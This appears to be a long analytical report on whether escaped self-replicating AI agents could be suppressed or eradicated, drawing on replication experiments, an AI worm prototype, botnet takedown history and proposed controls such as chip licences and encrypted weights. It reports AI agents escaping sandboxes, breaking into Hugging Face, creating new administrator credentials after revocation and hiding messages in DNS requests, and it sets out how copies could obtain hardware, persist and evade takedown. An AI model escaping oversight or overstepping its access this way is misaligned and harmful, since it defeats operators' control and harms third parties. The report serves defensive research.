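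Others reply that graphics cards are too widely available for that. Agents could recruit people to buy gaming cards in shops, or to set up a fake start-up that orders servers. The agents could also look for data-centre operators that ask few questions, or countries with loose rules. One participant in the debate had rented three servers with eight H100s each the week before, and nobody had checked his identity. Even if large data centres turned the agents away, a small set-up in an ordinary office would use too little power to attract attention. The agents could also work in dozens or hundreds of separate cells with different security arrangements, so investigators who found one cell would learn little about the rest.

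Both sides expect suppression of the agents to work, but they disagree about whether people could eradicate them. Those who think the agents could keep buying hardware concede that governments could shut them out of most of the supply, and that the agents' position would worsen as manufacturers and sellers took more care over new cards. They claim only that people might be unable to remove the last of the agents.

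Buying or renting a machine also exposes the agent in ways that theft does not. The agent needs a delivery address, a human accomplice or a payment account, and an investigator can trace any of these to a machine. But an agent that keeps paying for a rented machine may hold on to it for a long time, because the provider has no reason to investigate.

### Fifteen television boxes

The most direct challenge to the finite-hosting argument is *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), which Anthropic published in October 2026. Zhou and Freeman asked whether a model could run on cheap household devices instead of expensive hardware. They bought 15 off-brand Android television boxes for about $55 each, or $825 in all, and ran Google's Gemma4-26B-A4B on them, an open-weight model with about 26 billion weights.

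No single box could hold the model, so the researchers split it by layers, which process each token in order. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026), each box held two layers. Each box ran its layers and passed the result to the next. The model is suited to being split this way because it uses only about 4 billion of its weights for any one token. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, or about 34,000 tokens a day, which is roughly 25,000 English words.

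The researchers also tested whether a small model, Qwen3.5-9B (9 billion weights), could adapt to unfamiliar hardware. It got inference running on eight of nine types of machine. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* lists a small hobbyist board, Apple computers, ordinary servers and a specialised Google chip among the nine. Conventional malware usually works only on the systems it was written for, so this ability would considerably widen the range of possible hosts.

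In a separate test of spread from device to device, the researchers removed several of the difficulties. The eight devices were Android emulators, programs that imitate an Android device, running in Google's cloud. Each accepted remote commands without a password, so breaking in was trivial, and Zhou and Freeman call the result an upper bound on real-world success. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion weights, spread to all eight devices in four of five trials and to seven in the other.

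But GLM-5.2 did not copy itself. Its file takes up more than a terabyte, far too much for the emulated devices, so it ran on a separate server throughout and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each target. No other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence without direction from GLM-5.2. Some had the option of asking a larger model for help but could not use it well.

The study shows that a small model can run on cheap devices and that a large model can organise the spread, but it does not show any model doing both. Zhou and Freeman write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" (quoted in NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?*). They forecast that a model with about 30 billion weights will reach the required level by the end of 2026, based on the past growth of a general index of AI ability. However, a model can improve on that index without improving at this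 particular task. The smaller model would also have to match what GLM-5.2 did with about 25 times as many weights and a server that somebody else provided.

### What 34,000 tokens a day would allow

At 0.39 tokens a second, a command of 100 tokens takes just over four minutes to write and a short program of 1,000 tokens takes 43 minutes. That is fast enough to check a few machines each day, write a small script or send some emails. The model is good at single steps of this kind. Lasn (2026) ran it on a laptop in *What a Local LLM Can Do in 2026*, and it used software tools correctly in all 14 checks and wrote working code for all ten small functions.

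It would be too slow to hold a live conversation or compete with a human administrator for control of a machine. Long reasoning before each action would slow it further and might not be worth the time. When Lasn let the model make private notes before answering, the ten functions took 14 minutes instead of 51 seconds, and only five worked.

The model would also have to keep reading the growing record of its actions. In *Running Gemma 4 26B at 5 tokens/sec on a 13-year-old Xeon*, Findley (2026) found that an old server read text about three times as fast as it wrote. If the television boxes had the same ratio, they would take more than two hours to read a record of 10,000 tokens. However, software can store earlier work so that the model reads only what is new.

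Setting up a new host would be slow as well. Anthropic estimated that at the speed of the boxes, Qwen3.5-9B would need 28 to 51 hours to get inference running on a new device, and the Gemma model 71 to 150 hours. A conventional worm can infect tens of thousands of vulnerable machines in minutes. An AI worm could narrow this gap by using ordinary code for routine work and using the model only when something unexpected happened. It could also save a procedure that worked on one kind of box and reuse it on the next.

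Even a very large fleet would have little computing power. The Kimwolf network had more than two million hijacked devices at its peak, mostly Android television boxes. Anthropic calculated that that many boxes could run about 133,000 copies of the Gemma model, with a combined capacity of roughly 40 H100s. Tom's Hardware adds that the measured speed benefited from having all 15 boxes on one local network; they would be slower across the internet.

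Renting 40 H100s at $1.90 an hour each costs about $670,000 a year, or about $5 for each of 133,000 copies. Even if each television box drew only five watts, the electricity for one copy's 15 boxes would cost many times that. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* mentions the idea that a replicator could cover its running costs by selling its services on a freelancing website. On these figures, a copy running on television boxes would earn next to nothing by selling raw computing power. It might earn more by selling finished work, if it found customers, but it would be competing with much faster models. Such a copy survives because the owners of the boxes unknowingly pay for its electricity.

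A growing population of copies would share the work of infecting devices, so Tom's Hardware makes the threat look misleadingly small when it calculates that one agent would need about 6,300 years to infect two million. One copy becomes 133,000 after about 17 doublings. At one doubling a week, this would take about four months, provided that nobody removed any copies and they never ran short of vulnerable machines. Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time of days.

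They worry more about persistence than power. They imagine that autonomous replication could take the form of a slow, distributed "digital slime mold", as Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* reports, though they also consider a fast model that breaks into data centres. They want people to make devices harder to infect and to prepare for a world in which replicators "are here to stay". The slime mould's copies would be hard to eradicate. But a population spread over devices in two million living rooms, with the total capacity of 40 graphics cards, could do only a limited amount of reasoning. It might do more damage by using the devices in other ways, for instance to flood websites with traffic, but ordinary malware can do that without a language model.

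### A worm that runs on its victims' computers

In 2026, a research group led from the University of Toronto built a prototype worm that runs an open-weight model on graphics cards in the machines it takes over (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*). Weaker machines run only the agent software and send model queries to an infected machine that has a card. The attacker pays nothing for each new infection, and the worm needs no account that an AI company could close. The researchers withheld much of the design, gave the worm no way to evade detection and consulted the Canadian government before publishing.

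They released it in a sealed network of 33 virtual machines, including ordinary servers, Windows computers and smaller connected devices, and gave each machine a common, known weakness. In 15 seven-day runs, it gained high-level access to 23 machines on average and copied itself to 20. The longest chains of copies reached seven generations. According to Clark, a single full attempt succeeded about 37 per cent of the time, but when one copy failed, others tried the same machine again in different ways.

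This weakens the finite-hosting argument in three ways. The rent no longer matters, because the victims pay it. Only machines with a graphics card need O'Reilly's large transfers, and the rest receive just the small agent software. And one machine that can run the model can support copies on many that can't, so infected machines can far outnumber those able to run it.

The same design gives responders a target. A copy on a machine without a card cannot reason once it loses contact with every machine that has one. Guan and colleagues say that removing any single point would not halt the worm, which is correct if it has reached several cards. But a typical company network may have only a few, so administrators could start with the machines that have them. As in Palisade's experiment, the main limitation is that the researchers had made sure every machine could be broken into.

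### How unattended copies decay

Most unmaintained software eventually stops working. Passwords and access keys expire. Hosting companies suspend accounts when bills go unpaid, and owners reinstall the operating system on slow computers. Disks and power supplies fail. Updates fix the flaws an agent used to get in. A copy that survives all of this still has the abilities it started with, while security teams get better tools.

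According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models still struggled to keep access to machines in 2025. Newer models may do better.

In principle, a self-maintaining agent could repair some kinds of decay and not others:

| What goes wrong | What the agent could do about it | Where repair fails |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials expire | Renew them in time, or create or steal new ones | It notices only after it has lost access |
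| Bills go unpaid | Earn or steal more money, or move to a stolen machine | Its work is worth less than its rent |
| The owner reinstalls the system | Nothing on that machine, though another copy may break in again | No other copy can reach the machine |
| An update closes the flaw | Stay on machines it already holds and look for other flaws | The remaining flaws are too hard for it |
| Hardware fails | Move beforehand, or pay a person to replace the part | The machine dies without warning |
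| Defenders' tools overtake it | Download a newer model | Nobody publishes a better one that fits its hardware |

A running copy can fix problems with its software and money. Once its machine is gone, only a copy somewhere else can replace the lost one. A lone copy will therefore fail eventually, however clever it is, and a population of copies will last only if it replaces the ones it loses.

In the Toronto experiment, the worm exploited three weaknesses that became public only after its model's training had ended, by reading the published warnings. This is some evidence that, to shut out such an agent, defenders must fix new flaws faster than it can learn to use them.

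If the agent replaces its outdated model with a newer one, the model that originally escaped is no longer running. The new one may refuse the task, as Palisade's larger Qwen model often did. The agent also relies on developers to keep publishing improved models. If they stopped, it would have to train its own, which is far beyond what it could do on borrowed graphics cards.

Suppose, for illustration, that an average copy would lose its funding after 60 days, its operating system after 200 days and its hardware after five years, if each were the only danger. The rates of loss add up, so a copy facing all three lasts about 45 days on average. If the agent solves its funding problem, the average rises to about 180 days. In section 4's terms, decay is the part of the removal rate, μ, that occurs without anyone trying to remove copies. A 45-day limit has little effect on a population whose copies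 each need an hour or a day to make another, but a population whose copies each need two months will die out even if nobody acts against it.

Decay most affects copies that depend on many machines at once, such as one spread across Anthropic's 15 boxes. If each box is switched on and connected 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all 15 are available 86 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent each, that falls to 46 per cent. If a box also stays infected for 100 days on average before somebody resets or discards it, the group loses one about every seven days. Preparing a replacement would take the Gemma model three to six days at Anthropic's estimated speed, so the copy would spend roughly half its time or more on repairs. It would also need spare boxes holding the same layers, because with two layers missing the model can't run, even to repair itself. A saved set-up procedure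 would cut this work considerably, but no experiment has tested whether a group of boxes can keep itself running.

### Smaller models and the weakening of the scarcity argument

The hosting calculations apply to today's models, but the amount of hardware needed for a given ability keeps falling. The position paper *Small models, big threats* (2026) measures how open models have become more capable while needing less hardware, and argues that existing rules are poorly suited to threats that need little computing power.

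Several hobbyist projects show that the minimum hardware needed to run a model is falling quickly. Findley ran the same Gemma model at about five tokens a second on a 13-year-old server that cost less than $300 and had no graphics card. That is 13 times the speed of Anthropic's television boxes at less than half the price. Tom's Hardware's *Jailbroken PS4 runs 9-billion-parameter AI model* reports that a developer compressed Qwen3.5-9B to about 4.5 gigabytes and ran it on a games console from 2013. He claims 31 to 39 tokens a second but doesn't say how he measured it. drumih's *turbo-fieldfare* software is meant to run the 26-billion-weight Gemma model on a MacBook in about 2 gigabytes of working memory, so the rule that the weights must fit in memory has exceptions.

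In each of these cases the machine's owner did the work, often with patience and expert knowledge. An agent would have to do it without help on a device it had never seen, but once someone has published a method, the agent can download it. Household devices are also improving. TechRadar notes that some newer security cameras and video-conferencing kits contain chips designed to run small AI models.

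However, Patel made his remark about H100 prices while arguing that computing power will become more expensive as AI becomes more useful, which would make it harder for a copy to keep running. He reasons that a card that could do a software engineer's work should rent for more than $250,000 a year. At that price, an agent that needed one card would have to earn about $685 a day to pay its rent, and the owner of a hijacked card would have a much stronger reason to find out why it was busy. Higher prices would not protect old consoles and television boxes from hijacking, because few people would want to rent them even then.

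Scarcity therefore gives lasting protection only against the most capable models of the day, which will probably stay large and need professionally run hardware. It protects only temporarily against any fixed level of ability. A model that needs two expensive servers in 2026 may be matched a few years later by one that runs on a gaming computer. If the first could do serious harm, the second will be able to as well, unless defences have improved.

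## What worm and botnet takedowns achieved

Police, security firms and network companies have spent more than twenty years fighting programs that run on other people's computers without permission. These programs are far simpler than an AI agent, but they present much the same obstacle to removal. The machines have millions of owners, most of whom don't know that anything is wrong. Criminals usually organise infected machines into a botnet, a network that takes orders from an operator. Many takedowns work by cutting the operator off from the machines, which would achieve nothing against a self-maintaining AI agent that has no operator.

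### A worm that lost its authors

Conficker, a worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to the next), began spreading in November 2008 through a flaw in Windows, according to eWeek's *Conficker*. Some versions also spread on USB sticks. Each infected machine regularly computed a list of internet domain names and checked them for new instructions, so the worm's creators had to register only one of those names to regain contact.

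The Conficker Working Group set out to block the worm's domain names before its operators could use them. The coalition included security firms, the registries that manage domain names and ICANN, the body that coordinates them. ICANN's *Conficker Summary and Review* reports that by March 2009 the worm's creators had responded with versions that used domain names more aggressively and let infected machines contact each other directly. The coalition kept blocking names, and ICANN (2010) says the containment effort lasted nearly a year. It relied mostly on voluntary cooperation, and SecurityWeek reports that local laws sometimes made it difficult to block names in countries' national domains.

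On 24 July 2009 more than 5.5 million internet addresses had active infections, according to figures in InternetNews' *Researchers*. The number of infected computers could be higher or lower, because several computers can share an address and one computer can change its address.

The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review of the campaign funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, concluded that the coalition's greatest success was stopping the worm's authors from using the botnet, and that its greatest failure was not cleaning the infected machines, though that may have been an unrealistic goal. According to SecurityWeek, at least four million addresses were still trying to make contact when the review came out. The coalition also failed to identify the worm's authors, according to iTnews' *Conficker Working Group identifies successes and failures*, although Microsoft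 had offered a $250,000 reward.

Many countries then worked with internet providers to clean their customers' computers. CIO's *Cleaning up botnets takes years, if ever, to complete* reported that about a million were still infected seven years after the outbreak. If that figure is roughly comparable with the 2009 count of addresses, the number of infections halved about every two and a half years. At that rate, the last copy would disappear in the 2060s.

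Microsoft had published a patch for the Windows flaw that Conficker exploited, but the worm could also guess passwords such as "0000" and "coffee". Nearly four years after the patch came out, only about 8 per cent of infected systems lacked it, according to Dark Reading, and poor passwords explained most of the other infections. Owners also had little reason to look for the worm, since it rarely caused them immediate trouble.

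### Police who took over the controls

Emotet, which appeared in 2014, was a service that criminal groups used to get malware into victims' computers. Authorities in eight countries took control of it in January 2021, according to Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021). OCCRP's *Europol* (2021) reports that the network ran on several hundred servers and that Ukrainian police had identified two suspects. ITPro's *Europol takes down 'dangerous' Emotet botnet* adds that investigators had spent nearly two years mapping the network and had traced its money, including $10.5 million that passed through a single cryptocurrency platform.

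The police redirected machines infected with Emotet to their own servers. They then used the seized servers to send an update that deactivated Emotet on any machine that still connected to them, according to Arete's *Good Europol Hunting* (2021). Emotet was active again in November 2021, ten months later, because the update could not stop people who still had the program from using it again. An AI outbreak could return in a similar way if somebody restarted an idle copy.

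The operation against PlugX also used the malware's own controls to remove it. PlugX is a spying tool, and the Chinese government paid a hacking group to develop this version, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*. Courthouse News reports that the French security company Sekoia found the control server in September 2023 and that French police had control of the infrastructure by July 2024. The authorities sent PlugX a built-in command that made it delete its files, stop running and erase itself.

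The FBI first tested the command to make sure it would not affect anything else on the computer. According to the U.S. Justice Department, the FBI obtained nine warrants from August 2024 to delete PlugX from computers in the United States, and had removed the malware from about 4,258 computers and networks by the time the last warrant expired on 3 January 2025. The owners learned of this only afterwards, through their internet providers. TechTarget's *FBI removes Chinese PlugX malware from 4,258 U.S. computers* explains that the FBI feared the hackers would make changes if they heard about the plan.

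France and other countries ran their own clean-ups. But PlugX had turned up in more than 170 countries, according to Engadget's *DoJ remotely cleaned thousands of computers infected with Chinese malware*, and an American warrant has no force outside the United States. In countries whose authorities did not take part, machines stayed infected unless their owners cleaned them.

### Kimwolf and the limits of seizure

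The operators of Kimwolf, the botnet of hijacked television boxes, adapted much faster than PlugX's creators. They reached the boxes through residential proxies, services that rent out household internet connections. A flaw in these services let the operators connect to other devices in the same home, and many television boxes accepted commands without a password.

Nobody knows exactly how large Kimwolf became. TechRadar's *A massive new DDoS botnet has already snared 1.8 million devices* reports a count by the security firm XLab. Techzine's *Kimwolf botnet affects 2 million Android devices* reports a slightly higher count by Synthient, a start-up that tracks proxy services. US court documents give a figure of more than one million, according to Help Net Security's *Suspected KimWolf botnet admin arrested over DDoS-for-hire operation*. Akamai estimates that Kimwolf and its parent botnet,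 Aisuru, together include one to four million devices.

Lumen, a network company, blocked more than 550 control servers of the Kimwolf and Aisuru botnets in four months, but Clubic's *Comment ces chercheurs tentent d'enrayer les botnets Kimwolf et Aisuru* says the operators set up new ones within hours each time. In December 2025 unknown parties took down Kimwolf's control domains at least twice. The operators then stored the address of their control server in the Ethereum Name Service, a directory whose records are kept on thousands of computers around the world. CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say* points out that this leaves investigators with no company to serve with an order. If the directory lookup fails, the malware tries a hidden address on Tor, a network that conceals where a server is.

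Researchers found this seventh version on 3 February 2026, according to Unit 42's *Kimwolf v7*. On 19 March, US authorities seized domains and servers belonging to Kimwolf and three other botnets, while Canada and Germany acted against suspected operators. The four botnets had infected more than three million devices, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks*. The version that stores its server addresses on the blockchain had already been running since February, according to Bada's *Boîtiers Android TV* (2026). Canadian police arrested an alleged operator in May. It is unclear whether the people behind earlier versions also wrote the seventh. Unit 42's dated observations of its servers end before the March seizures, so they don't show that the new design survived.

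Repairs to the proxy services may have weakened Kimwolf more than the seizures did. Synthient's disclosure of the flaw on 2 January 2026 slowed Kimwolf's spread "somewhat", according to Krebs on Security (2026). In November, Krebs (2026) reported in *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* that dozens of proxy providers had fixed their networks, which had helped break Kimwolf into much smaller pieces. Network operators could manage attacks from these pieces far more easily. The repairs, seizures and arrest overlapped, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed.

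In early November 2026, Kimwolf was fragmented but not gone. An infected box stays infected until its owner wipes or destroys it, and other botnets have copied Kimwolf's way of spreading. On 2 November Google and its partners also announced that they had dismantled a separate botnet of more than 1.3 million television boxes. The malware came with the boxes, and Google holds a manufacturer responsible.

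| Malware | Reported size | Who acted | Legal power | Time taken | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker | 5.5 million addresses (2009) | Security firms, ICANN, registries | Mostly voluntary cooperation | Nearly a year of containment | About 1 million computers still infected after seven years |
| Emotet | Several hundred control servers | Authorities in eight countries | Criminal investigations and searches | About two years | Active again within ten months |
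| PlugX | Found in more than 170 countries | French police, the FBI, other national authorities | In the US, nine warrants for remote deletion | 16 months from finding the server to the last US warrant | About 4,258 US computers and networks cleaned; others untouched where nobody acted |
| Kimwolf | 1 to 2 million devices | Network and proxy companies; US, Canadian and German authorities | Seizure warrants, criminal charges | About five months from the first server blocks to the seizures | Much smaller pieces, with no reliable total |

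### What each method depends on

Seizing a control server works when infected machines depend on it for orders. Sinkholing exploits the same dependence. Whoever controls the domain name or the network route can redirect the machines' requests to a harmless server, which also gives investigators a list of infected addresses.

A botnet without a central server is harder to redirect, but it can be done. Sality, which dates from 2003, passed commands directly between infected machines. On 31 August 2026, the security company CrowdStrike and authorities in several countries carried out a "peer-to-peer sinkhole operation" against it, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*. In such operations, investigators typically insert their own machines into the network until the infected ones communicate mainly with them. This can work as long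 as the copies communicate and cannot tell an impostor from another copy. The operation didn't clean the infected computers, which was left to internet providers and victims.

A removal command works only if the copy carries it out. PlugX had an erase function, and Emotet accepted updates from whoever controlled its servers. An AI agent might have no such function, and could treat a command to delete itself as an obstacle to work around. Arrests require a human operator and achieve little if someone else has the code.

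Patching flaws and wiping machines don't depend on a botnet having a central point or an operator, so these methods would still work against self-maintaining agents. But somebody has to do the work on every machine. Conficker lasted so long because millions of owners had to act separately, whereas a few dozen proxy companies could close Kimwolf's route into home networks.

### Suppressed, but still there

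None of the four campaigns eradicated the malware, but all of them reduced what it could do, for ten months in Emotet's case and for years in Conficker's. This fits the view that suppression is common and eradication is rare, although four famous cases are a biased sample, because malware that dies out quickly doesn't need an international campaign. Even when malware is built to remove itself, some of it can remain. One version of Conficker removed itself in May 2009 but left behind a component and the network through which infected machines contacted each other.

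Leftover Conficker infections were harmless to most people because the coalition kept the worm's creators from reaching them, which required continuing to block the domain names. Senki's *Conficker Working Group*, an archive of the campaign's documents, warns that a surviving infection is a sign of an old, neglected machine on which other abuse is likely. More than 12,000 separate networks contained such infections every day when the archive's figures were compiled.

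The evidence from the other cases is less reassuring. Some people who could rebuild Emotet remained after its takedown. Kimwolf's fragments can still launch attacks, though smaller ones. Removing one botnet may also help its rivals. Shortly after US authorities dismantled the RapperBot botnet in 2025, the average number of machines contacting Aisuru's servers each day rose within days from about 50,000 to nearly 200,000, according to Clubic. Botnets compete for the same vulnerable devices, but the timing does not prove that Aisuru took over RapperBot's machines.

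### Malware without operators and agents that need none

Sceptics can fairly say that society already lives with malware it cannot eradicate. Conficker was still on a million computers in 2015, and hardly anyone noticed. The worm met premise 3 of the irreversibility argument in practice, because nobody found and reached every copy, yet its creators could not use the copies that remained. On this view, leftover AI agents would be one more nuisance for internet providers to manage.

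Defenders of the argument reply that Conficker became harmless because it could not adapt. Once its creators lost contact with it, the surviving copies could only repeat what they had already been programmed to do. An AI agent that carries its own weights could still plan after being cut off from other machines, so seizures and arrests would not disable it in the same way.

This reply is convincing against the comparison with Conficker, but malware with active operators is a better comparison for a capable agent. Kimwolf's operators replaced blocked servers within hours and moved their list of server addresses out of the authorities' reach. An agent able to do the same would restore itself at least as persistently, and police could not arrest it. But defenders reduced Kimwolf to fragments while its operators were still working to keep it going. The repair that helped did not depend on finding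 a server or an operator, so the ability to adapt is not enough on its own to defeat suppression.

How far that success carries over to AI agents depends on how many ways they can find to break into computers. Kimwolf relied heavily on one flaw, which a few dozen companies could fix. Conficker outlasted its patch by years with only one other way in, which was weak passwords. An agent that learns of new flaws from published warnings, as the Toronto worm did, could keep finding new ways in.

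Takedowns are also slow, which weakens the sceptics' case. The authorities needed about two years to prepare the Emotet takedown, and the American part of the PlugX clean-up took more than four months. A population of AI agents that doubled every ten days would grow about 4,000-fold in four months if nobody removed any and it did not run short of machines. Blocking and patching can start much sooner than a coordinated police operation, so the early response would depend mainly on companies and network administrators.

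Agents that cooperate have to exchange messages, which investigators could block or imitate, as in the operation against Sality. Copies that never communicate would avoid this risk, but each would have to find its own machines and solve its own problems. These copies might be the hardest to eradicate, but they would be less able to do damage that requires many machines working together. A single very capable copy could still be dangerous by itself.

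## Technical means of finding and stopping copies

Investigators who took down botnets had to use whatever weaknesses they could find in malware that had already spread. Before any AI copies escape, developers, chip makers and cloud companies could prepare ways to find and stop them. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that there is currently "no single plug to pull" because a strong AI system runs across many computers. Most proposals therefore try to control something a copy needs, such as a rented server, a chip, a password or a network connection.

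### Checks on people who rent computers

Cloud companies can verify customers' identities before renting them powerful machines. These checks weaken premise 1, that copies run on independent compute, because an agent that can't open accounts will struggle to spread across many hosts. Nearly every host needs to have the checks in place before an escape, since an agent only has to find one without them. Coverage today is patchy. The models in AISI's 2025 tests all failed a check that required a selfie, but people have rented servers with eight H100s each without showing any identification.

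Sign-up checks also don't stop an agent that uses somebody else's account. When OpenAI's agents attacked the website Hugging Face in July 2026, they used working access tokens that real users had left exposed in a public dataset. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call validating customers' details a "wicked problem", one that needs constant adjustment because each solution can create new difficulties. To reduce the number of places to check, Barnett suggests that governments restrict small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and offer them remote access to large data centres instead.

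If a copy is running on a rented machine, the provider can suspend the account, disconnect the machine and keep its disk for investigators. This counts against premise 3, that nobody can find and reach every copy. Cloud companies already suspend accounts for abuse, but they can trace where else the copy went only if they have kept records of payments and network traffic.

A copy running on rented GPUs is hard to notice because many ordinary customers also rent GPUs to run AI models. A provider could compute a digital fingerprint of the stolen weights file and search its customers' disks for a match, but the fingerprint changes if the copy alters a single weight or stores its weights at lower precision. The search would also require inspecting innocent customers' files. Providers will probably learn of most copies from somebody the copies have attacked.

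### Chips that report their location or need permission to run

A chip can prove roughly where it is if it holds a secret key that its owner cannot extract. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem much closer.

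Barnett wants governments to require such a mechanism in new AI chips and to make the chips stop working if they cannot prove their location. If owners could turn the mechanism off, it would reveal nothing about the chips that matter most. Even a perfect system would only show investigators where the chips are. That would help with premise 3 by giving them a list of machines that might host a copy, but they would still have to find out what each machine was running.

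A licence built into the chip would go further. Axios reports that in 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed chips that work only with valid authorisation. If licences expired regularly, the issuer could stop a chip by not renewing its licence. This is the most direct challenge to premise 1, because a hundred machines with a hundred owners would no longer be independent if one organisation could stop them all.

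Responders would not need to know which chips held copies, because they could refuse to renew a whole class of licences until the owners showed what they were running. This would also interrupt a great deal of lawful work. Versions of the technology exist, but the think tank says they need better protection against skilled attackers, and that the countries with access to advanced chips would have to agree to build the technology into all of those chips.

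### Weights that only approved chips can read

A developer can also encrypt the weights file and keep the key on a separate server, which releases it only to chips that prove their identity and show that they are running approved software. Nvidia's data-centre cards have supported this kind of proof since the H100. A thief who took the encrypted file could not run it anywhere else. This counters premise 2, that any surviving copy can restart the spread, and it is the only mechanism here that disables idle copies.

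For this to work, the developer has to encrypt every copy before the theft, including the intermediate versions saved during training. After the July 2026 attack, OpenAI moved the saved versions of one group of research models into restricted storage and began changing the encryption keys.

The chip must still decrypt the weights to run the model, and Barnett's warning that someone could reconstruct weights from the hardware's physical behaviour applies here too. If a single readable copy gets out, the protection fails permanently for that model. An agent that controlled approved machines could also start more copies on them. Binding weights to hardware also doesn't prevent the copying of open-weight models, because their developers publish the weights in readable form.

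### Identifiers, passwords and network connections

Agents could carry an identifier that links them to a responsible person or company. A website that received a harmful request could then report the agent, and the agent's operator or the identifier's issuer could withdraw its permission to act. An escaped copy would drop its identifier or steal another, so identifiers help against escaped copies only if enough services refuse agents without a valid one. That would weaken premise 4, because copies would find it harder to earn money and rent machines. No such system covers the internet today, and an agent can often pass for a human visitor where websites don't require identification.

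Passwords and access keys are easier to control because services already require them. MuleSoft, a subsidiary of the software company Salesforce, sells Agent Kill Switch. According to Axios, it lets an operator halt a single request, an agent or a company's entire account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the stop order works even if the agent tries to evade it. But a company has to connect its agents to the product in advance, and the product can't control credentials that other organisations issue.

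Revoking an agent's existing credentials may not be enough to keep it out. On 5 July 2026, OpenAI revoked its agents' credentials for Artifactory, an internal service that supplied them with software packages. Three days later, the agents used another flaw in Artifactory to get back onto the internet. On 19 July, agents running a different model found a stolen signing key that earlier agents had left in storage, along with code for using it, and created a new administrator credential for themselves. If an agent can make new credentials, revoking the old ones achieves little, so responders must also replace the signing key.

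Banks and cryptocurrency exchanges can also freeze an agent's money, which would end its leases on rented machines. This also counts against premise 4 for copies that pay for their machines, but not for copies on hijacked ones.

Network companies can block the addresses of known copies and look for unusually large transfers. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for traffic patterns typical of AI training spread over many sites, though he thinks competent adversaries might evade detection. The same approach could detect weights being copied, which would slow replication (premise 4) and reveal where some new copies are. Internet providers already have the equipment to block addresses, but a small enough message can slip through. In September 2026 an OpenAI research model reached an outside chatbot by hiding its messages in requests to the domain name system, the internet's address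 directory, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. Each request can carry about 150 bytes, so sending a compressed 13.5-gigabyte model this way would take around 90 million requests. Network monitoring is therefore much better at catching the transfer of a model than at stopping agents from communicating.

### A copy that moves twice

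Suppose someone steals a model with 27 billion weights and runs it as an agent on a GPU rented from a major cloud company. The agent soon copies itself to a small hosting company abroad, and from there to people's gaming computers.

At the major cloud company, nearly every mechanism applies. The company has a customer's name, a payment method and a record of the traffic, and it can disconnect the machine within minutes of deciding to. But at one gigabit a second, the agent can send its 27 gigabytes of weights abroad in less than four minutes. If the company acts an hour later, it stops the original but misses the new copy, though its traffic records may still show where the weights went.

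The foreign host accepted cryptocurrency and did not ask for identification. It may ignore a foreign company's complaint, and an order from a foreign court may take months. The network that connects the host to the internet could block the machine's address, but this might also block other customers' websites. A licence in the chip would work without the host's consent, but small hosts often buy second-hand hardware, which is less likely to have one.

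Once the agent has broken into gaming computers, responders have no account to suspend or lease to cancel. They have to apply the methods they use against botnets, one machine at a time. Internet providers can warn customers or disconnect them, and software companies can fix the flaw that let the agent in.

| Mechanism | Major cloud company | Small foreign host | Privately owned machines |
|---|---|---|---|
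| Identity check | Works unless the account is stolen or somebody lends a name | Works only if the host carries it out | Does not apply |
| Takedown by the provider | Fast once the provider knows | Depends on the host or a local court | No provider, so each owner must act |
| Chip location and licence | Works on chips that have them | Works on such chips without the host's help | Absent from gaming cards |
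| Encrypted weights | Stop the copy from running | Stop the copy from running | Stop the copy from running |
| Agent identifier | Services can refuse a copy without one | Same | Same |
| Revoking credentials and payments | Ends the lease and any stolen logins | Harder if the agent pays in cryptocurrency | Ends stolen logins only |
| Network blocking | The provider can isolate the machine | A connecting network can block the host | Home internet providers can disconnect customers |

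A model too large to run on a gaming computer could not take the last step, so data-centre controls would stay useful for longer. For the smaller model, the outcome depends on how quickly somebody notices the copy at the major cloud company. After the agent has moved on twice, encryption is the only mechanism in the table that still works everywhere, and it would have prevented the outbreak.

### The attack on Hugging Face

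An attack in July 2026 gives some idea of how long detection can take. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran the agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, inside its research environment and switched off some of its usual safeguards. The agents got out onto the internet on 8 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board. Some of them concluded that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their test.

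OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, ran commands on dozens of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face detected and contained the attack without knowing who was behind it. It made the attack public on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI to investigate unusual activity on its own network, and on 20 July it connected that activity to the attack.

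OpenAI had full authority over the machines and evidence of a problem weeks before the attack, but did not recognise how serious the problem was. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. The staff on call linked it to the same kind of test but advised that the test could continue.

Nine days passed between the start of the break-in and the day OpenAI traced it to its own agents. A population of copies that doubled every day would grow about 500-fold in that time, but one that doubled every ten days would not quite double. So the same delay could be disastrous or tolerable, depending on how fast the copies multiply.

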